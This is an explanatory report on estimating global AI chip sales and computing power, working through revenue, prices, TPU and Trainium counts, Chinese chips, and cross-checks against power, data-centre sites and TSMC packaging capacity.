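AMD is harder to estimate because its data-centre division mainly sells both Instinct GPUs for AI and EPYC processors for ordinary servers, and AMD rarely reports their revenue separately. The best evidence is AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, about 40% of the division's $12.6 billion. Lisa Su, its chief executive, also said that quarterly revenue from the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimated the other quarters by assuming steady growth, from about $0.7 billion in the first to $1.8 billion in the fourth.

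Epoch AI had no such total for 2025 and could no longer reasonably assume steady growth. In April, new American export controls stopped sales of the MI308, AMD's model for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge. Demand for another AMD chip, the MI325X, was weak. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue fell to between $0.8 and $1.3 billion in the second quarter, then recovered to between $1.5 and $2.4 billion in the third, when the MI350 series arrived. AMD confirmed that its third-quarter results included no revenue from MI308 shipments to China.

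Prices are uncertain as well. Epoch AI uses $10,000–15,000 for the MI300X, for which Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000, and $10,000–20,000 for the MI325X. The newer MI350X cost $22,000–25,000, so the estimated number of chips depends on how much revenue came from each model.

The resulting intervals for AMD are much wider than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold 46,000 MI300Xs in the second quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval from 31,000 to 65,000, or about 45% either way. Its interval for Nvidia's B200 in the same quarter is about 17% either way.

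This has little effect on the world total because AMD sells far fewer chips. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 add up to about 480,000 Instinct chips, or 0.55 million H100e, which is a sixth of Nvidia's 3.3 million H100e that year. A 45% error in AMD's total would be about 250,000 H100e, less than half the size of a 17% error in Nvidia's.

### Revenue up to autumn 2026

The comparison with Huang's figures ends in October 2025, when Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion. Quarterly revenue has since doubled. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, and the company then reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October. Together, these two quarters brought in about as much as all of 2025.

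The October quarter included the first production shipments of Rubin, which Nvidia sells in systems called Vera Rubin. These shipments brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The same article gives $106 billion for Nvidia's "Compute & Networking" segment, but this isn't the compute revenue the method needs, because it includes networking and comes from a different breakdown of Nvidia's business.

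Ratios from 2025 give a rough count for the quarter. Revenue excluding Rubin was $87.6 billion. If compute was 84.5% of that, as in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, and hardware was 97% of compute, about $72 billion came from older chips. At the 2025 price range for the GB300, that would be 1.5 to 1.9 million chips, compared with the roughly 0.9 million Blackwells that Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2025.

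Treating all the older chips as GB300s is a simplification, though not an extreme one. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* forecasts that Blackwell will make up over 70% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs in 2026, led by the B300 series, and Hopper only 7%. The price is a bigger concern. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* describes an industry-wide shortage of memory chips and rising component prices. If Nvidia has passed those costs on, the same revenue represents fewer chips.

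The same ratios would leave about $16 billion of Rubin revenue for chips, enough for 330,000 to 430,000 chips at GB300 prices. The true number is probably lower, because each recent Nvidia generation has cost more per chip than the last.

AMD (2026) reported that its data-centre revenue more than doubled year on year in the second quarter of 2026. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $8.5 billion, up 97%. Su also said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled. If servers and Instinct AI chips make up the whole division, Instinct revenue must have grown by less than 97%.

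Epoch AI estimates server sales of $1.9 to $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Doubling those figures and subtracting them from the $8.5 billion gives a rough ceiling of $2.8 to $4.6 billion for Instinct. This ceiling applies only to the quarter with $8.5 billion in sales, when AMD was just starting to ship its MI450 series. Asianet Newsable reports that the company expects data-centre growth to accelerate in the fourth quarter.

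## Counting Google, Amazon and Chinese chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so they don't publish chip revenue or prices. Analysts instead use the accounts of Google's supplier, Amazon's occasional statements and satellite images of Amazon's data centres. For China, they compare other analysts' counts of Huawei's chips and take the number of chips Cambricon sold from its annual report.

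### Following Google's money through Broadcom

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, which gives Epoch AI a starting point:

TPUs sold = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share ÷ average price per TPU

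Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025. Some of that came from networking chips, but Broadcom's executives put the share from custom accelerators at about 65%, or $13 billion. The company calls these accelerators XPUs. If Google accounted for 90% of XPU revenue, it spent about $11.7 billion on TPUs.

The 90% is less certain than the other two figures because Broadcom doesn't publish its customers' shares. The evidence is better for 2024, when Google and Meta were the two main buyers of its custom chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting this from Broadcom's $8–8.5 billion of custom-chip revenue leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google. Google's total capital spending then rose by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the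 same rate, it reached $12–13 billion. This is a loose check, since TPU spending may not have kept pace with spending on buildings and other equipment. However, other analysts' models also produce estimates of $11–13 billion.

### Building a price from costs

Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom by adding up four components:

- the logic die, which does the arithmetic. Its cost depends on TSMC's price per wafer, the size of the die and the proportion of dies that work
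- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), priced by generation and capacity
- advanced packaging, which joins the die and the memory
- power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the selling price left after production costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. At 50% it would sell for $2,000, and at 65% for about $2,860. Epoch AI considers all three margins plausible. The bank UBS estimated 55%, while Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% in early 2026 and implied the margin was closer to 60–65%.

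| TPU | Cost to Broadcom | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 70 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 80 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 230 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 190 |

One semiconductor research firm's prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e are close to these medians. Outside estimates for the v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000. The same v7 revenue would represent 50% more chips at $8,000 each than at $12,000.

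These prices cover only the chip module, with its memory and circuit board. Google pays separately for networking, which Broadcom also reports separately.

### A worked estimate for fiscal 2025

The average price depends on which TPUs Google bought. Epoch AI's table of January 2026 implies that about 79% of the chips in fiscal 2025 were v6e, 10% v5e, 8% v5p and 3% v7. At the median prices:

average price = 0.79 × $4,100 + 0.10 × $2,700 + 0.08 × $6,000 + 0.03 × $12,000 ≈ $4,350

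$11.7 billion ÷ $4,350 ≈ 2.7 million TPUs

Those chips total about 2.3 million H100e. Adding up the table's quarterly figures for the same period gives nearly the same totals, but this isn't an independent check because the mix came from the same table.

Estimates of the mix of TPU versions are largely guesswork. Google discloses little about it, so Epoch AI relies on conversations with experts and on when each chip became available. Epoch AI believes that TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. However, Google produces inference chips and larger training chips at the same time, so the v5p stayed in production while the v6e replaced the v5e.

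As with Nvidia, an error in the estimated mix of older and newer chips affects total computing power more than the number of chips. In January 2026, experts persuaded Epoch AI that newer TPUs had replaced older ones faster than it had assumed. Its revised estimate, which also used lower margins, was only 5% higher for the number of TPUs but 36% higher for their computing power.

Google's share of chip spending also understates its share of the world's compute. At these prices, Google paid about $5,000 per H100e for its TPUs. A GB200 costs about $15,000 per H100e at the central price used for Nvidia's sales, so a dollar spent on TPUs buys roughly three times as much rated speed as a dollar spent on GB200s.

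### Broadcom's 2026 quarters

Broadcom's AI revenue has grown much faster than one would expect from the 2025 figures. It rose from $8.4 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (NAND Research, 2026) to $16.7 billion in the third, which ended on 2 August (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth. Custom accelerators made up 73% of the third quarter's AI revenue, or $12.2 billion, almost as much as in the whole of fiscal 2025.

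In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100e. That was about 65% more chips than in the second quarter and twice the computing power. According to the January table, Broadcom shipped almost as many TPUs a year earlier (about 780,000), but they were equivalent to only 0.8 million H100e. Most of those were v6e chips. The average TPU shipped in the 2026 quarter counts as 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a v7.

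This estimate fits Broadcom's revenue reasonably well. At $12,000 each, 800,000 chips would bring in $9.6 billion, or 79% of the $12.2 billion. HSBC had forecast that Google would provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. The match could be partly luck, because the price is uncertain and the quarters may not line up. If the 800,000 chips belong to the calendar quarter, the TPUs would account for about two-thirds of custom-chip revenue, because two of that quarter's three months fall in Broadcom's fourth quarter, when revenue was on course to be higher.

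### Why the old shares no longer work

Until 2026, an analyst could treat Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue as the TPU share, but Broadcom now also sells TPUs to Anthropic. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) described an agreement under which Anthropic would rent 600,000 v7 chips through Google's cloud and buy 400,000 directly from Broadcom.

The 400,000 chips would come in finished racks worth about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. A rack also contains equipment not included in the $12,000 module price. If Broadcom reported the full $10 billion as custom-accelerator revenue, an analyst who divided it by $12,000 would count 833,000 chips, more than twice the true number.

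Even well-informed outsiders can assign an order to the wrong customer. After Broadcom announced a new custom-chip customer in September 2025, Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, believed that OpenAI had ordered about $10 billion of Broadcom's chips. Patel and colleagues identified the customer as Anthropic. Mistaking the TPUs in this order for chips designed by OpenAI would have left about $10 billion out of the TPU total.

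OpenAI has since become a Broadcom customer with its own chip. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that Broadcom shipped OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeno, in the third quarter and expected production shipments of Meta's MTIA chip in the fourth. An analyst who kept using a 90% share would overcount TPUs once Broadcom had revenue from either chip. Tan also expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027, with OpenAI second.

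Some TPUs no longer pass through Broadcom. Google split its eighth generation into two chips, the 8i for inference and the 8t for training. Broadcom supplies the 8i, which began production shipments in the third quarter, and the Taiwanese company MediaTek is working on the 8t. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) forecasts that MediaTek will ship nearly 5 million custom AI chips in 2028, more than ten times its 2026 figure, which implies fewer than 500,000 in 2026. A count based on Broadcom's accounts misses any TPUs among MediaTek's chips.

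It is also unclear whether Broadcom's price includes the HBM on the TPU. CRN reports that Broadcom "doesn't supply memory to customers", in a passage about memory shortages that delay data centres. This may refer only to the ordinary memory in servers. If it also covers HBM, the modelled price is too high because it includes memory that Broadcom didn't sell, and the true number of TPUs is larger than estimated.

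### Amazon's 1.4 million chips

Amazon designs its Trainium chips through Annapurna Labs, a company it acquired, with help from the design firms Marvell and Alchip. These firms reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis puts Amazon's cost at about $4,000 per Trainium2. Amazon doesn't publish quarterly Trainium revenue, so analysts can't divide it by the cost per chip to estimate how many chips there are. Epoch AI therefore first estimated the number from the data centres that house them.

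Its best evidence was Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that two sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025: 714,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. Amazon had officially confirmed the chip type only for New Carlisle. To get from the two sites to a total, an analyst has to divide by two more shares:

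total Trainium2 = chips at Rainier ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

Epoch AI put the first share at 70–85%, because SemiAnalysis had estimated that about 15% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity was older than Rainier. Its range for the second, 60–90%, was a rough guess. A model with these ranges gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a still higher figure, 2.5 million, and wrote in its table notes that it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

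On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate to match, removing about 1.1 million chips, or 700,000 H100e. That was nearly 5% of the world total Epoch had published in January.

Amazon's figure also needs interpretation. The company said on its earnings call that it had "landed" "over 1.4 million" chips, which doesn't give an exact count or make clear whether the chips were already working or only delivered. The number also probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests these ambiguities add about 10% uncertainty, which is small compared with the original error.

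Most of that error probably came from the shares. If Rainier held a million of the 1.4 million chips, it had about 74% of them, whereas the January total implied only 41%. The site estimates may also have been too high. Epoch AI now thinks Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2 chips by mid-2025, but it also estimates that the two Rainier sites alone had 750,000 at that time. Both can be true only if Amazon sent every chip there and installed it immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's older Trainium capacity.

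Evidence on chip production pointed to a lower number well before Amazon's announcement. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. According to SemiAnalysis, production in 2024 was about a quarter of production in 2025, which implies a total of just under 1.4 million chips over the two years. The forecast could easily have been wrong, but a gap of more than a million chips was a reason to doubt the data-centre estimate or at least give it a wider interval.

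The count of Amazon's other chips is much rougher. Estimates for its older designs, Trainium1 and Inferentia, range from 200,000 to a million chips in 2024. Each is only about 30% as fast as a Trainium2, so even a million would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's custom chips. The omission of Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, is more serious. Epoch AI left it out of its February 2026 model for lack of evidence, so the model's underestimate of Amazon's total grows with each quarter of Trainium3 deliveries.

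### Conflicting counts for Huawei

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are China's leading domestically designed AI chips. Epoch AI has no revenue model for them and instead combines other people's estimates. For 2024, most analysts estimate 400,000 to 450,000 of the 910B, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimates about 50,000 of the newer 910C.

Estimates for 2025 differ more. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to move quickly to the 910C, the investment firm Bernstein expected an even split between the 910B and 910C, and the US Commerce Department put the total at just 200,000 chips. The last column below gives these counts in H100e, with each 910B counted as about 0.35 and each 910C as about 0.77.

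| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may include only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported HBM until export controls tightened. Both numbers could therefore be roughly right, with the department's measuring how many chips China can make unaided and the other measuring how many Huawei shipped. This explanation is a guess, but it matters for forecasts because production that depends on foreign parts can't continue once those parts run out.

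Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because it is far more detailed than the others, which are public only through press reports. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. This looks too narrow, since it excludes the 390,000 that Bernstein's mix implies, and Epoch AI calls the intervals for its Huawei unit counts "relatively unprincipled". The disagreement barely affects the world total, as 530,000 H100e is about 5% of the chips sold in 2025, but it could change an estimate of China's domestic supply severalfold.

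### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon, a Beijing company, designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces. Its 2025 annual report gives the number of chips it made and sold, along with the percentage changes from 2024. These totals combine the Siyuan 590, its data-centre chip, with small "edge" chips for other devices, so Epoch AI has to separate the two:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
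|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2024 | 127,673 made in 2025 ÷ 5.098 | 25,042 |
| Chips sold in 2024 | 117,436 sold in 2025 ÷ 3.016 | 38,943 |
| Edge chips sold in 2024 | 38,943 − 25,042 | 13,901 |
| Average price of an edge chip | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,901 | about 471 yuan |
| Edge chips sold in 2025 | 3.39 million yuan ÷ 471 yuan | about 7,200 |
| Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 | 117,436 − 7,200 | about 110,200 |

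The third step assumes that every chip Cambricon made in 2024 was a Siyuan 590 and that the company sold them all that year. Independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s support this. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or 80%, which also fits the assumption because Cambricon's largest customer provided 79% of its revenue. The assumption has little effect on the 2025 estimate, which would rise by only 7% even if Cambricon had sold no edge chips that year.

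Dividing Cambricon's 2025 revenue by its estimated 110,200 chips gives an average price of 58,760 yuan (about $8,500), just below the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported in the press that September. This makes the chip count among the most reliable for any maker. At 0.26 H100e each, the chips total about 29,000 H100e, roughly a twentieth of Huawei's total. According to Bloomberg, Cambricon aims to sell 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690.

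### The makers left out

Epoch AI doesn't count chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel or start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. It judges that chips from the makers it omits account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It admits that it did only shallow research on most of these makers and partly assumed that one as large as AMD would have attracted more attention.

With about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the omitted makers would have needed roughly 2 million to reach 10%. Generous assumptions leave the named companies well short:

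- Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, mostly older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If it had 900,000 and each was a third as fast as an H100, they would add 300,000 H100e.
- Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each about as fast as an H100 on paper. It later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so it probably sold far fewer, but the full target would add 250,000.
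- Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025. At the average price of about $11,000 per H100e across all AI chips, that would be 45,000.

These add up to about 600,000 H100e, or 3% of the total. To bring that to 2 million, Microsoft, Cerebras and the remaining makers would need another 1.4 million between them. This seems unlikely, but outsiders can't rule it out because Microsoft has released little information about its Maia chips.

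By late 2026 the omitted chips also include Jalapeno and new MTIA chips. Broadcom's revenue gives a rough ceiling for them. If 800,000 TPUs brought in $9.6 billion of its $12.2 billion in third-quarter custom-chip revenue, everything else brought in $2.6 billion. The same share of Broadcom's fourth-quarter forecast would be $3.4 billion. At the TPU v7's price per H100e, the two quarters' $6 billion would buy about 1.2 million H100e, which brings the omitted total to 1.8 million.

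The 10% threshold has also risen. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for quarterly sales, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year, and 10% of that would be 5 million. The claim therefore probably still holds, unless Microsoft or the start-ups have grown much faster than their public record suggests. Newer chips from makers already on the list, such as Amazon's Trainium3 and any TPUs that MediaTek supplies, may now account for more of the missing computing power than the makers left off it.

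## Checking the count against electricity, data centres and chip factories

Analysts need evidence other than revenue and prices to test a sales-based count of AI chips. They can compare the count with figures for the electricity the chips use, the data centres that house them and the few factories that make them. Most published comparisons use some of the sales data, so they are less independent than they look.

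### From a chip's rated power to a whole site

A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously. For an H100 this is 700 watts. The processors, memory and other parts of its server raise the figure to 1,275 watts per GPU, and other computing equipment in the building adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts of "IT power". The site also needs power for cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of its total power to its IT power is its power usage effectiveness (PUE), and Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners. A site therefore needs about 1,700 to 2,000 watts for each H100.

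These overheads explain why two Epoch AI totals for power demand differ. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts (GW). That figure covers only the chips, at their TDP. Epoch AI also estimated that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. This estimate multiplies TDP by 2.5 to include everything else on the site, which leaves about 12 GW for the chips.

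The multiplier may be slightly high. Epoch AI's own overheads for GB200 systems give a multiplier of 2.1 at a PUE of 1.2 and 2.4 at a PUE of 1.4, which would make the total 25 to 29 GW.

Actual consumption is even lower, because Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, and chips waiting to be installed draw no power.

The 30 GW figure is calculated from chip sales, so it can't be used to check them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, forecast that AI data centres would reach about 21 GW in 2025. If 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were in operation, as Epoch AI estimates, the 30 GW would fall to 18–24 GW, a range that includes the ITU figure. This match is only weak support because the ITU figure is a forecast, not a measurement.

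### Working back from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

A company's own power figure makes a better test. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is about 1.1 kilowatts (kW) per H100e. The conversion reverses the earlier steps:

H100e = total IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

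The result depends heavily on the type of chip, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The last column shows how many H100e OpenAI would have if it used only one type.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e | H100e in 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 930 W | 0.32 | 2.9 kW | 0.65 million |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,450 W | 1.0 | 1.45 kW | 1.3 million |
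| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 W | 0.66 | 1.3 kW | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,220 W | 2.5 | 0.88 kW | 2.2 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.5 | 0.83 kW | 2.3 million |

OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. This implies that OpenAI had about 1.5 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. At that ratio, an H100e needs 1.06 kW, so 1.9 GW would power 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes some A100s, which lower that total slightly. For the end of 2024, when more of the chips were older models, the same method gives only 384,000 H100e for 0.6 GW, or about 1.6 kW each.

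OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant IT power or the power of whole sites. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% probability, partly because the whole-site reading would give OpenAI just over a million H100e, which Epoch considers surprisingly low.

A second way to estimate OpenAI's computing power is to divide its annual rate of spending on cloud computing by the price of renting one H100e for a year. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, about a third more than the power-based estimate.

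The close match for 2025 supports the conversion from watts to chips. It is much weaker evidence for the world total, because OpenAI used less than a tenth of the chips sold and because the assumed mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips comes from the sales estimates.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

From above, an AI data centre can be recognised by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating capacity, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI worked out from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products how capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. It then calculates:

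IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

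Air-quality permits offer another way to estimate a data centre's power demand. Data centres normally need one for their diesel generators, and the generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest sites have far less backup power than they use. Companies sometimes state a site's power or number of chips. Six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

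Epoch AI believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Analysts then convert power into chips, as in the OpenAI example. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the type from the owner's recent purchases, so this step also depends on sales data. The type of chip greatly affects the estimate. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Trainium chips, at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Abilene has less power, 824 MW, but more computing capacity, at 1,019,000 H100e.

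### Why the known sites fall short of the total

Adding up known sites leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI has retired its older dataset of GPU clusters, which covered 10–20% of the total in March 2025. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, put the coverage of its newer list of AI data centres at 26% on 31 March 2026, with 5.2 million H100e at known sites out of 20.2 million worldwide. By 6 November, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

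The missing capacity has several causes:

- Many sites under 100 MW attract no press coverage, and together they could hold a lot of chips.
- Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024.
- Some local governments don't put permits online.
- Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.
- Chinese sites are hard to verify from public sources. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch AI's data, counts only three among 86 sites.

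Analysts also have to separate AI from ordinary cloud computing. According to *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed 1 GW but use only about half of that for AI.

The list still allows a rough estimate of global power capacity in late 2026. In late November it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total site power. If those sites make up 45% of the world's capacity, the total is about 35 GW of IT power, or 45 GW including cooling and other overheads. The uncertainty in the 45% share alone gives a range of 26 to 68 GW for the total with overheads. Epoch AI measures coverage in computing power rather than watts, which adds uncertainty.

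A site list is mainly useful for revealing a sales count that is too low. If the known sites held more chips than the makers had apparently sold, either the sales count would be too low or the site estimates too high. An excessive sales count would be much harder to spot, because the surplus chips could be in unlisted buildings or in storage. The coverage percentage doesn't help, since it depends on the sales count.

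### What the factories could have made

Factory capacity, by contrast, can expose a count that is too high. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through an advanced packaging process at TSMC called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). It places the logic dies and stacks of HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring connects them. TSMC packages several chips on each wafer, so its capacity sets a ceiling:

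maximum number of chips = packaging wafers × chips per wafer × share that work

The supply of HBM also limits how many AI chips can be made, because a chip can't be finished without it. The supply of advanced logic wafers is a looser limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four main American designers used only about 11% of that supply in 2024 and 2025, and they could have outbid phone and computer makers for more.

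TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily in between, TSMC could package about 640,000 wafers in 2025. For HBM, Epoch AI relies on Micron, one of the three main producers, which said the market was worth about $35 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of each component was needed to make the chips in its sales count. It allowed about eight weeks between packaging and sale, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold. By this estimate, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 87% of the packaging capacity and 90% of the HBM in 2025. With the same mix of chips, TSMC could have packaged at most 15% more chips, and memory makers could have supplied HBM for at most 11% more. The true number of chips is therefore unlikely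 to be much higher than the estimate, unless the capacity figures are too low.

Epoch AI elsewhere puts the share at over 90% for both components. Much of the difference probably comes from the period it uses for supply. That calculation compares the year's chips with packaging capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, which was only 580,000–625,000 wafers because TSMC was still expanding.

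Packaging was the tighter limit early in the year. The four designers used an estimated 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter, so almost no chips beyond those in the sales count could have been packaged in that period. HBM became scarcer later, and the designers' share of it reached 97% in the fourth quarter.

Since the 87% starts from Epoch AI's own sales count, other analysts' wafer estimates provide a more independent comparison:

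| Designer and year | Wafers implied by Epoch AI's count | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JP Morgan) |

JP Morgan's and Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and AMD agree to within about 10%. JP Morgan's figures for Google are 19% higher than Epoch AI's in 2025 and 37% higher in 2024, but they cover all of Broadcom's wafers and may include chips for Meta. JP Morgan hasn't published its method, so it may rely on some of the same company statements as Epoch AI.

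Factory output should exceed sales, because some finished chips don't reach a customer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, new export restrictions had left it with 600,000–700,000 H20s that it couldn't sell to China. Counting wafers alone would wrongly add these chips, about 800,000 H100e in total, to the stock in use.

Gaps between supply and use can also be informative. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four designers accounted for only 64% of HBM supply, leaving about $2.65 billion unexplained. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone. At typical prices, those shipments would explain $1.3–1.7 billion of the gap.

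Analysts expected TSMC to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Steady growth to that level would give about a million wafers that year, 1.6 times as many as in 2025. If sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold, each wafer would have to carry about 1.6 times as much rated speed as in 2025. Faster chips provide some of this gain. If they don't provide all of it, either sales grew less than 2.5-fold or TSMC expanded faster than expected.

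### Smuggled chips

Official records can also give the wrong location for chips after they are sold. Smugglers have moved Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls, and trade statistics give an idea of the scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In September 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries' trade records can also disagree over the value or origin of legal goods.

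Court cases provide more direct evidence but cover only the schemes that investigators found. Fortune (2026) reports that American prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These amounts shouldn't be added together, because some of the same servers may be included in both.

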